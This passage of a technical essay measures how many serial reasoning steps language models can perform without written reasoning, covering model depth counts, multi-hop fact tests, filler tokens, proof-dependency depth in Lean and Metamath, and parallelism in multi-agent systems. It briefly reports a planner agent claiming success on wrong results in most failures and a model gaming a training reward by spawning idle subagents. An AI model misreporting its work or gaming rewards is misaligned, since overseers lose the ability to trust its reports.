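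The count also depends on the rules. Those of Sheffield and colleagues, whose measure Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published, are looser. Redwood's count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps, less than half of the figure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the same model. The saving comes from three changes:

- Packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value makes the sums shorter.
- Multiplying by a fixed weight and adding can count as one operation.
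- Most of the rescaling can run alongside other work.

The general formula by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,976 for this model, close to the detailed count.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth is overstated because each of its 61 layers twice balances a table of 16 numbers by repeated rescaling. Redwood counts 100 steps each time, or 12,200 in total, though the calculation uses no learned weights. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the 17,000-step ceiling for open models.

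Depth grows slowly as models get bigger. Redwood finds that in open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Redwood expects depth to grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Other designs could raise depth much faster. Redwood and Brown-Cohen et al. both consider a model that feeds its internal vectors back into its first layer instead of writing a token. With 1,000 such steps, the opaque depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Running them twice doubles the depth, which would take standard models three to four years at the rate Redwood expects.

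### Chains of facts without written reasoning

Layers and gates set an upper limit on c, and tests of chained facts measure how much of that limit models actually use. For example, "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" is a two-hop question, because the model has to find the age (86) before it can find the element (radon). If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps in its activations.

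In January 2026, a test of this kind used facts that models already know, combined so that the model was unlikely to have seen the answer to the whole question. It drew on ages at death, atomic numbers, Nobel and Oscar winners, and the order in which US states joined the union. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The results, with each model's best prompt, were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
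|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. There is a small risk that the Gemini scores are too high, because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. The test counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

The same models did better when they had to recall several facts and add them up, with no fact depending on another. One would expect this if models can do fewer steps in series than in parallel, though the gap was smaller than the test's author had predicted. Chains were also much easier when the facts were in the prompt. Given a table for each hop and several copies of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop questions. Part of the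 difficulty is therefore recalling facts from memory at the right moment.

The layer at which a model works out the first fact matters, because the model can recall the second fact only afterwards. If the layers that hold the second fact come before that point, it is too late to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a test of this by Biran and colleagues, who found the first answer in early layers and the second hop in later ones. When they copied the model's state from a late layer back into an early one, the model could correctly answer up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong.

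How a model learned its facts also affects whether it can combine them in one pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on made-up facts, so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answers. The models couldn't combine two such facts without writing out their reasoning. They could at least sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one from their original training. This could be a problem for amplification, which keeps teaching X new things by further training. But amplification also trains X on the combined questions, which the experiment did not do.

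### Room and depth

Models can also do better on such questions when given extra tokens, even meaningless ones. In the January test, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

These filler tokens can't lengthen the chain of serial steps. The model processes every token with the same layers, and a vector can use information only from lower layers, so any path from the question to the answer passes through each layer at most once, no matter how many filler tokens lie in between. Filler adds capacity for parallel work, so a model that benefits from it was limited by parallel capacity as well as depth.

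Brauer and colleagues tested how filler tokens affect two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks gives a short system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then asks for 3da − 79. The model has to start from 51 and compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On the other tasks, filler before the question didn't help, so the extra tokens have to come after the question.

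Applying DeepSeek V3's final output step to earlier layers revealed the intermediate values in its activations. Without filler tokens, the values appeared in successive layers at the answer position, with the early values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With filler tokens, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over those tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The arithmetic chain therefore takes up layers when the model works silently and tokens when it writes out the steps.

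Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what it stores at the filler tokens by copying the stored activations from one problem into the model's run on another with the same arithmetic but different numbers. Across 409 pairs, the first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th among the second run's candidate answers. It ranked first just 6% of the time, so the filler carries only part of the calculation.

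A second task required adding two numbers recalled from memory, such as two atomic numbers. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, both numbers were readable in its activations but the sum was missing. The model had done the lookups in parallel but failed at the addition, which depended on them.

### What GPT-6 Astra changed

The scores rose abruptly in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions and put each at least 20 times to Astra and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions to answer at once. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to a capital city's airport, and the questions differed in how far back the chain started:

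| The chain starts from | Lookups in a row | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The city of Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The last row adds only that Einstein was born in Ulm, which the model surely knows, so the drop from 62% to 20% looks like a limit on chain length rather than a gap in knowledge, though the 20% comes from only 20 replies. Length isn't the only factor, since Astra was right every time on another chain of about five lookups, which ran from a flag to a country, its national drink, the grain used to brew it, and a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. Neither model could decode a message when it had to infer the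 code from one example.

Subramani suspects that Astra is a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, still treated this as a rumour in September. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist has announced that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten two-hop questions in the January test. If the announcement is right, depth measured in gates can't account for most of the progress since GPT-4.

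Looping could help even without much extra depth, because running the same layers again gives the model another chance to recall a fact that it couldn't use the first time. Biran and colleagues achieved this by copying a late state back into an early layer. Subramani proposes this as an explanation, and reports that OpenAI instead says Astra is simply more intelligent. Subramani objects that extra intelligence must still work through some mechanism that lets the model look up more facts in a row.

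*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) tried to measure the same ability in human time, using 37 sets of tasks that Astra had to do without a written chain of thought. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The first estimate for tasks with short answers was two and a half hours, with no upper limit, because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the sets. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The paper's final range was 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that the imaginary failures largely determine this result, and that Astra might well succeed on some real tasks as long as the imaginary ones.

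The results for individual kinds of task are more informative about serial depth than the combined figure. Astra made no mistakes on 1,000 chained lookups of up to ten hops. Its time horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 90 seconds for Sudoku, and only 15 seconds for KenKen, a puzzle that combines Sudoku with arithmetic. A person who spends half an hour on a maths problem may spend much of it searching for the right approach, while a wide network can instead recall many approaches at once. In a hard number puzzle, many deductions depend on earlier ones, and there is less to recall.

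Astra also has too little room for computation on some of these tasks. Adding 500 filler tokens after the question raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by another 12 points, from 77% to 89%.

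## How deep proofs are

GPT-6 Astra can follow about four or five links in a row without writing anything down, if at least one link is a fairly rare fact. Whether that is enough for useful work depends on how long the chains in real tasks are. The best measurements come from mathematics, because a computer-checked proof contains a complete record of which results depend on which.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. You can read each theorem in Mathlib as a question and the results its proof cites as subquestions. Their proofs cite further results, down to three axioms. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped the whole library as of February 2026. They counted 308,129 declarations, which are named items such as theorems (79% of the total) and definitions (16%), and 8.4 million citations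 between them. Each declaration counts once however many proofs cite it, so 308,129 is a count of distinct questions.

The citations form 84 layers, so the longest chain runs through 84 declarations. The top layer holds the 119,633 declarations that nothing else cites, or 39% of the library. From the 60th layer on, each layer has fewer than ten declarations, so a second worker would have almost nothing to do in the last quarter of the chain, near the axioms.

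### Why the files are deeper than the theorems

Mathlib's declarations are in 7,563 files. Each file lists the files it imports, which Lean has to compile first. The longest chain of imports has 153 steps linking 154 files, nearly twice the 84 declarations in the longest chain of citations.

A chain of files can be longer than the chain of theorems in them, even though one file can hold dozens of theorems that build on one another. This is because importing a file brings in everything it contains and everything it imports in turn. Suppose file A imports file B, and B imports file C. That makes three layers of files. If the theorem in A uses only a lemma from B that needs nothing from C, the chain of theorems is two long. This is common in Mathlib, where a file typically uses only 1.6% of the declarations in a file it imports.

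Li and colleagues also found that 17.5% of imports are redundant, because the file would get the same material through its other imports. Removing them leaves the layers almost unchanged, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the depth reflects logical necessity. An import is redundant only when a longer route to the same file exists, so the longest chain never contains one, and removing them all could never shorten it. The low use of imported material suggests instead that a good part of the 153 steps comes from how people divided up the files.

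Li and colleagues give a second figure for the files, a critical path of 161. It answers a different question. The 153 counts import steps and treats all files alike, while the critical path is the chain of files that takes longest to compile. But if both figures came from the same set of imports, no path could contain more than 154 files. The build data must therefore include extra imports, and the paper does list 47,201 links for it, against 23,570 in the import graph. (The larger number equals the public and private imports that Li and colleagues count elsewhere, 45,289 and 1,912.)

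The reported parallelism is 22.4, shown as 7,563 files divided by 161, but that division gives 47. The 22.4 would make sense as the total compile time divided by the compile time of the critical path. Either way, a few dozen workers are enough to build the library about as fast as possible.

### What a layer leaves out

The 84 layers count each declaration as one call, so they leave out the steps within each proof. The 79,910 proofs written as lists of commands to Lean average about four commands each, but one command can set off a long search or calculation. The layers also leave out the unfolding of definitions, which Lean must do to see whether two expressions match. Raising to a power unfolds into multiplication, and multiplication into addition, which makes a chain of three. The typical definition has a chain of seven, and some in measure theory have chains of up to 60.

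Many of the citations have little to do with mathematics. Lean's compiler inserted 74.2% of the citations automatically. When somebody writes a + 0 = a, for example, the compiler adds references that specify what "+" and "0" mean for that kind of number. The most-cited declaration, with 89,936 citations, gives written numerals their meaning. The Chinese remainder theorem isn't among the 100 most-cited declarations. The longest chain of files starts at a result on prime numbers, passes through measure theory, topology and logic, and ends at a small program that checks which folders may import from which.

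The 74.2% is a share of all citations, and nobody has worked out what share of the longest chain these citations make up. The thin layers near the axioms are the most likely place for them. For a few basic facts about lists, Li and colleagues compare a mathematician's plan, which has four items, with Lean's record, which has seven.

The count also goes down to the axioms, which nobody does when proving something new. A mathematician who knows Mathlib, or a model that has learned its theorems as facts, can cite any of them directly, so the chain for a new result is only as long as the chain of new lemmas. The 84 layers therefore aren't comparable to Astra's four or five links.

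### Two plus two

Metamath is a much simpler proof language than Lean. Each step applies one axiom or earlier theorem, and the computer only substitutes expressions for variables. Metamath's proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is a small tree that somebody has measured completely.

The proof itself takes a few lines. It replaces the second 2 with 1 + 1, regroups 2 + (1 + 1) as (2 + 1) + 1, and uses the definitions of 3 and 4. But 2 and 4 are complex numbers in this library, so, as the Metamath Proof Explorer notes in *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999), the proof rests on the whole construction of the complex numbers. Anarcocap-socdem (2024), in *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, a question to the Metamath mailing list, quotes the program's own statistics:

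| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Longest path back to an axiom | 84 |
| Different theorems used | 619 |
| Steps in all their proofs | 12,178 |
| Steps if every citation is unfolded | 5,887,862,241,803 |

Unfolding the proof multiplies its size by about 480 million, which takes growth of only 27% per layer over 84 layers. Dividing the 5.9 trillion unfolded steps by 84 would suggest that 70 billion workers could work in parallel. With reuse, there are only 619 theorems to divide among the 84 layers, which is enough parallel work for about seven workers.

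The longest path happens to match Mathlib's 84, although Mathlib covers much of undergraduate mathematics and more. The two languages divide proofs so differently that their layers aren't comparable. Even within Metamath, the depth depends on where the counting stops. The project's home page gives 184 layers for the same theorem, and an earlier question by the same user, *Is there a proof for "2+2=4" without passing through the reals?* (2021), mentions 26,323 steps. The program's count is lower mainly because it stops at the basic laws of complex arithmetic, which the library now lists as axioms, and so leaves out the lemmas used to prove them from set theory. A version of 2 + 2 = 4 for the whole numbers of set theory skips the complex numbers and needs even fewer steps.

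### A chain of 458

The deepest measured proof here is of a theorem about finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of these groups is complete is one of the longest in mathematics, written by about a hundred people and spread over hundreds of papers and books. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate part of it into Lean. The agents wrote more than 994,000 lines in about seven months, reaching the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which identifies the simple groups that have a certain kind of subgroup.

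That theorem depends on 30,298 declarations in the project, and the longest chain below it has 458 steps. The count covers only the new code, so Mathlib's own layers add to this depth. But the median declaration's longest chain has only two steps, and 29.4% of declarations use nothing else in the project. Nie and colleagues describe a broad, shallow base with a narrow and very deep backbone.

Part of the depth surely comes from the mathematics, since the published argument is very long. Part may come from how the agents worked. When an agent couldn't prove a statement directly, another agent split it into simpler helper lemmas, and each split can add a layer. A person might have written the same argument as one long proof, with fewer layers and more steps in each.

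### One theorem, two sizes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it as Lean code. Dozens of people compiled it, and the next day Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

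*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a web page that maps the code, gives the size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, and an edition meant for readers has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the compact edition and it passed.

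The theorems didn't change, but the proof shrank by a factor of nearly 230. Total size is therefore a property of a particular proof. The only size that belongs to a theorem itself is the length of its shortest proof, which is usually unknown. The short version's 76,000 lines also don't measure the work of finding the argument, because the people who wrote it were rewriting an existing proof of 17 million lines.

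The longest chain of imports in the long proof is 203 files. The longest chain of theorems could be shorter, as it is in Mathlib, or longer. A proof can lose most of its lines without becoming shallower if those lines belong to lemmas that don't depend on each other. At the other extreme, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, shows the argument as 14 components in four levels.

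Dividing the number of items by the longest chain gives the average number of workers that each structure could occupy if every item took equally long and had to wait for the ones below it:

| Structure | Items | Longest chain | Average workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, declarations | 308,129 | 84 | 3,668 |
| Mathlib, files | 7,563 | 154 | 49 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath, theorems | 619 | 84 | 7 |
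| Bender–Suzuki theorem, declarations | 30,298 | 459 | 66 |
| Riemann hypothesis, long proof, files | 175,187 | 203 | 863 |

The first row has so much room for parallel work because it describes a library with over a hundred thousand separate top-level results. The Bender–Suzuki row is more realistic for a single theorem. But the assumption that every item has to wait for the ones below it holds for only some of the work in a proof.

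### Checking a finished proof

To check a theorem, a computer needs the statements of the results its proof cites, but not their proofs, and it doesn't have to wait for those results to be checked. A finished proof already contains all the statements, so a program can check every declaration at the same time and accept the whole proof if none fails. This is the same shortcut as checking a supplied list of shuffled positions, and it makes the serial depth two calls, however many layers the proof has.

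Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker called con-leche accepted the 1,468,418 declarations behind the long proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. That is at most three and a half hours of work for a single thread. Another checker, nanoda, took nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads. Lean's own checkers use one thread and take much longer, but that is due to the programs, not the proof.

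Compiling the source code, unlike checking the compiled result, has to follow the chain of imports, which still limits the speed. A checker also can't finish before it has checked the slowest single declaration. Five of the 175,187 files exceeded the default step limit of a third checker, lean4lean, because they contain long calculations. They passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

### Proving lemmas that somebody has stated

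Proving is also highly parallel if the lemmas are already written down. With a lemma, unlike a question such as "where is the item after 16 shuffles?", the caller knows in advance which answer the plan needs. One helper can prove the lemma while another proves what follows from it, and nobody needs to prepare for any other answer.

Lean supports this directly. An author can leave a proof blank, mark it as missing, and go on using the statement. The guide to the Riemann proof uses the same approach and includes a separate check that the hypothesis follows from one hard estimate about prime numbers, which is assumed. Rubinstein's draft explanation of the proof reduces that part of the argument to thirteen numbered hypotheses, which thirteen people could in principle work on at once.

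Definitions and theorem statements have to come first. In Mathlib, 43.9% of citations occur only in proofs, so once the statements exist, these citations don't force one proof to wait for another. The other 56.1% occur in the statements themselves, and an author can't state a theorem about a new kind of object before somebody has defined it. Stating the five Riemann theorems, without proving them, takes 51,692 declarations, all from Mathlib.

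A blueprint, in mathematics, is a full list of statements with arrows showing which statements use which others. Large projects have used blueprints to divide up work for years. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists worked from one, and took around 18 months to check one research theorem in Lean. Other projects used little of the available parallelism. The check of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years over eleven years, an average of fewer than two people at a time. In a case study that Li and colleagues mention, an AI prover worked through a blueprint in order of dependency, although that order isn't logically necessary.

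In the clearest measurement, by Nie and colleagues, proving lemmas in parallel on a schedule based on their dependencies cut the time for a set of test targets by 76.1%, a speedup of 4.2. This is far below the 66 workers that the Bender–Suzuki tree could occupy on average, but the test covered selected targets, and the speedup also depends on how many agents ran at once. The result does show that AI provers can already save time by working in parallel.

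The gain depends on the statements being right. If a lemma is false or too weak, everyone who built on it may have to start again. In a pilot with ten definitions and theorems, the agents translated six correctly into Lean without review and nine when a reviewer gave feedback. The books and papers also had errors, including missing hypotheses and a wrong divisibility condition. In one part of the project, reviewers sent back 11 of 14 sections after the first review, even though Lean had accepted the code.

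### Finding the right lemmas

A long chain is much harder to rule out when writing the blueprint. Nie and colleagues gave their system three sources. While working through them, it found that it needed twelve more, which supplied 680 of the roughly 1,040 pages it consulted. Whenever an agent found that a result was missing, the system suspended the task, formalised the missing result, and then resumed or restarted the task. That result might need another one, and so on. Nobody could have assigned these questions at the start, because each came up only through work on the one before.

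This was the easy version of the problem, since the proofs were already in print. For a new theorem, the lemmas may not exist yet. The newsletter *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a report in *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge and Claude needed months of repeated work under expert guidance. An idea that succeeded in a toy version of the problem suggested which construction to try on the real one, and only then could Claude propose how long that construction had to be.

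However, steps that happened in sequence need not have depended on one another. Another team might have tried a hundred constructions at once without waiting for the toy version, and one of them might have been right. The prover that Nie and colleagues built does something similar on a small scale. It abandons a way of splitting a theorem when one of the helper lemmas looks hopeless and tries another, and several copies could try different splits at the same time. This takes more total work but shortens the chain, as in the search through 32 contracts. It works when there are few enough possible plans to list, and fails when the right plan rests on an idea that nobody would have had without the earlier failures.

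The *Quanta* report contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October 2026 release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. The number of prompts measures how often a person had to step in, but it doesn't limit how many steps the model had to take in a row, because a single prompt can set off a very long chain of thought.

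## How deep plans and agent tasks are

People can check the parts of a finished proof in any order, but whoever carries out a plan often has to finish one action before starting the next. This chain of actions is separate from the chain of reasoning that produced the plan, so a plan needs three numbers:

- The number of actions in it.
- Its makespan, which is the number of rounds it takes if actions that don't interfere with one another happen in the same round.
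- The serial depth of working it out.

Makespan comes from scheduling, where it means the time when the last job finishes. In classical planning, the branch of AI that deals with known starting points and actions with known effects, it means the number of rounds.

If ten trucks each have to load, drive and unload, the plan has 30 actions and a makespan of three. A caller can work it out by asking ten helpers to plan one truck each, which is a chain of two calls. In other plans the three numbers are very far apart:

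| Plan | Actions | Makespan | Serial depth of working it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trucks load, drive and unload | 30 | 3 | 2 calls |
| Solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 2 calls |
| Read out the message locked in Rivest's 1999 puzzle | 1 | 1 | About 80 trillion squarings |

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from peg A to peg B, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

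No two of these moves can overlap. The smallest disc moves on every other turn. Each time, it leaves a peg that the next move needs. Its own next move then takes it to one of the two pegs used in that move, so it can't move again until that move is over. At one move per second, the puzzle takes about twelve days, and adding more people wouldn't shorten it.

Planning the moves is much quicker. The usual method is to move the top 19 discs to C, move the largest disc to B, and then move the 19 discs from C to B. A caller can ask for both 19-disc plans at once, because it knows in advance where the discs will be after the first plan. The unfolded tree has 1,048,575 calls, but its longest chain is only 20 calls. If helpers share answers, they need to answer only 57 distinct questions, since each question consists of a number of discs, a starting peg and a target peg.

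An even shorter way is to work out move k directly from the binary digits of k. The discs are numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 20.

1. Count the zeros at the end of k. If there are z of them, the move is made by disc z + 1.
2. Remove those zeros. What remains is an odd number, 2b + 1, and the disc has already moved b times.
3. Even-numbered discs always travel from A to B to C and back to A. Odd-numbered discs go the other way round. The remainder of b divided by 3 therefore gives the disc's current peg and its next one.

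For example, 700,000 in binary is 10101010111001100000, which ends in five zeros, so disc 6 moves. Removing the zeros leaves 21,875, which is 2 × 10,937 + 1, so the disc has already moved 10,937 times. Dividing 10,937 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the disc is on C and now moves to A.

A caller can therefore ask about all 1,048,575 moves at the same time, and no helper needs another helper's answer. A language model needs over a million tokens in a row only if it writes the whole solution as one text. A thousand copies working in parallel could write about 1,049 moves each.

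Some planning problems probably have no shortcut like this, since planning under uncertainty is P-complete in the worst case. But the number of actions in a plan is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning it requires.

### Actions that depend on the last reply

The formula works because the rules fix where every disc will be. In many plans, though, the next action depends on the result of the last one.

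Suppose an agent has to take 20 actions and gets a yes-or-no reply to each. A plan that covers every possibility has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 decision points. Helpers can prepare all of them at once if each assumes a particular history of replies. Then no decision has to wait for earlier reasoning, but the agent still has to act 20 times and wait for 20 replies. If each reply could be any of 1,000 web pages, there would be about 10⁵⁷ decision points, too many to prepare.

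In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) call a task agentic if the best strategy that interacts with the environment scores much higher than the best answer possible from a single forward pass. They add that in such a task, later actions should depend on earlier observations, some important information should be hidden until the agent looks for it, and the agent should have to revise its strategy as evidence comes in.

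The score comparison alone doesn't measure depth. A task that requires looking up 32 contracts would pass it, because no model can answer without seeing them, yet an agent can do all 32 lookups in one round. The requirement that later actions depend on earlier observations rules out that case but doesn't specify how long the chain of dependent actions must be. Kim and colleagues require only that a task take more than three steps.

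Agents often discover the structure of a task as they go. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Xu, Tian and Jiang, 2026) therefore represents the work as a graph that grows during the run. The scheduler can start a call only after its inputs have arrived, and the result may add new calls to the graph.

### Parallelism in 233 computer tasks

The most direct measurement of how much parallel work such tasks allow comes from agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 233 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a phone across several shops or sorting a folder of documents by topic. A planner model splits each task among up to five workers. Each worker has its own desktop, so they don't have to share a mouse, and all of them share a folder for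 files.

In each round, the planner sends out instructions, waits for every worker to finish, reads their summaries and decides what to do next. In one successful run, the task was to mark loss-making months in red in a set of spreadsheets. In the first round, one worker found five files in the folder. In the second, five workers took one file each. The planner couldn't have assigned the files before knowing how many there were, so this method needs at least two rounds.

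Yu and colleagues count one step each time a worker looks at the screen and acts. They take the largest number of steps by any worker in each round and call the sum over all rounds the critical-path steps. Their measure of parallelism is W/S, counted in steps instead of calls, but it ignores the planner's own reasoning.

They also sorted the tasks by how their parts depend on one another:

| Type of task | Tasks | Success | All worker steps | Critical-path steps | Parallelism |
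|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 164 | 45.7% | 74.5 | 34.0 | 2.19 |
| Some parts need earlier results | 50 | 48.0% | 122.7 | 53.8 | 2.28 |
| Serial | 19 | 47.4% | 43.1 | 39.6 | 1.09 |
| All | 233 | 46.4% | 82.2 | 38.7 | 2.13 |

The planner kept about two workers busy on tasks that can be split and one on tasks that can't. Success rates were similar for all three types, so splitting doesn't seem to have made the tasks harder. Parallelism differed more between kinds of work. It was 2.78 for web searches but only 1.47 for tasks that involved searching and then filling in a document.

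Adding workers shortened the critical path, with diminishing returns. On a sample of 51 tasks, it fell from 60.5 steps with one worker to 39.0 with three and 33.3 with five. Amdahl's formula with a sequential share of 45% fits both drops well and would imply a minimum of about 27 steps, however many workers were added. Two drops are limited evidence, though, and any minimum would apply to this planner's way of splitting tasks, which may not be the best.

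### What the ratio measures

The parallelism of 2.13 depends heavily on how the planner split the tasks. A better split could have kept more workers busy, so the figure is roughly a lower limit on what the tasks allow. Parallelism was only 1.20 on the eight file-search tasks with independent parts. Workers could in principle have read those files separately, so the planner probably left some parallelism unused.

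Measured parallelism also falls when all jobs must wait for each other at the end of each round. For example, suppose one job needs 3 steps and then 20, and an independent job needs 20 and then 3. If neither waits for the other, both finish after 23 steps, and the parallelism is 46/23 = 2. If neither can start its second stage until both have finished the first, the critical path is 20 + 20 = 40 steps, and the measured parallelism is 46/40 = 1.15.

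The lower limit isn't strict, because unnecessary work raises the ratio. If a planner sends two extra workers to repeat what one is already doing, parallelism rises to 3 but the task finishes no sooner. Yu and colleagues found that the planner reached a parallelism of 1.71 on two web-navigation tasks they had classified as serial, because it sent out more work than the tasks needed.

The critical path is easier to interpret. If a run with a critical path of 34 steps solves a task, the task's serial depth is at most 34 worker steps. A failed run gives no such limit, and the averages in the table include the 125 tasks the system failed.

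Despite a parallelism of 2.13, the system took about as many sequential steps as one agent. Seed-1.8, the model its workers used, took 36.7 steps per task when working alone, and the team's critical path was 38.7 steps. The team did more than twice as much work in total and was more accurate, with a success rate of 46.4% against 27.9%.

The single agent often stopped early with a confident wrong answer, which shortened its average chain. It is fairer to compare only the tasks that both it and the team solved. On 29 such shopping tasks, the team cut the average chain from 43.1 steps to 31.7, since each worker could take a different shop. On 13 such web searches, the team lengthened it from 25.6 steps to 31.1. The single agent's searches were already short, so there was little left to shorten.

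Yu and colleagues give further reasons why the gains shrink:

- Workers who edit the same document can overwrite one another. On tasks that combine searching with filling in a document, the team took 59.2 steps in a row, and a single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 48.0. Both succeeded on only one task in ten.
- Workers receive written instructions, and the planner never sees their screens. This works badly when the next step depends on what a page or picture looks like.
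- The planner often can't tell that a worker has failed. In 111 of the 125 failures, the system reported success when the result was wrong. A single worker's mistake was the main cause in 59 of these cases, and the planner's splitting or merging of the work caused another 33.

The way earlier answers reach dependent questions also affects success. Each worker's instruction contains every earlier result the worker needs, much as each copy in weak HCH receives one complete question. When Yu and colleagues replaced these instructions with a message to continue or finish, success on the sample of 51 tasks fell from 39.2% to 27.5%.

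### Training a model to shorten the chain

A model can also learn to choose better splits. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to do so and describes the method in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). A main agent can create subagents that work at the same time, and the number of critical steps is

critical steps = Σ (steps by the main agent + the largest number of steps by any subagent),

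where the sum runs over the stages of the task. If the main agent takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then takes one step to combine their results, that is 32 critical steps out of 54 in total. A fourth subagent with ten steps of work would change nothing. Splitting the 30-step job into two halves of 15 would reduce the count to 17.

Moonshot limited the critical steps in training instead of the total steps, so splitting a task well let the model do more work within the same limit. It trained only the main agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Training the subagents as well would have made it hard to tell which agents had helped or hurt the result, since the final answer can be correct even when some subagents do poor work.

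The main agent could settle into doing everything itself, which Kimi Team call serial collapse, so they added a reward for creating subagents. But a model can collect this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. This is the same unnecessary work that inflates the parallelism ratio, and Kimi Team countered it by also rewarding subtasks that the subagents completed. They reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training, so that by the end they rewarded only the result.

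The largest reported gains are on WideSearch, a test that requires collecting many separate facts from the web. Kimi Team measured how long agents took to reach a given score, which combines the share of required items they found and the share of their reported items that were correct. A team of agents reached a score of 30% 3 times as fast as a single agent, and a score of 70% 4.5 times as fast. Between these two scores, the single agent's time grew about fourfold, while the team's grew about 2.7-fold, from 0.6 to 1.6 on the same scale. This fits the pattern Gustafson described, in which a larger problem adds parallel work faster than it lengthens the chain of sequential steps.

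WideSearch suits this method unusually well, because finding one item rarely depends on finding another. Moonshot also built many of its training tasks so that a single agent would run out of steps. The speedups therefore come from a model trained for wide tasks and tested on them, and they may be smaller on typical tasks.

The team also raised the success rate on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, from 60.6% to 78.4%. That gain doesn't show how deep the questions are, because a team can succeed by trying more possibilities or by keeping each agent's notes short. The successor model, Kimi K2.6, can create up to 300 subagents that take up to 4,000 steps in total, up from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. At those limits, the average falls from 15 steps per subagent to about 13, so Moonshot has mainly made its teams wider.

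### Teams on a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues tested whether teams of agents succeed more often than a single agent given the same amount of computation. They ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams consisted of agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents debating, or a mixture of coordination and direct exchange. Because the total budget was fixed, each member of a team had fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

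| Kind of task | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

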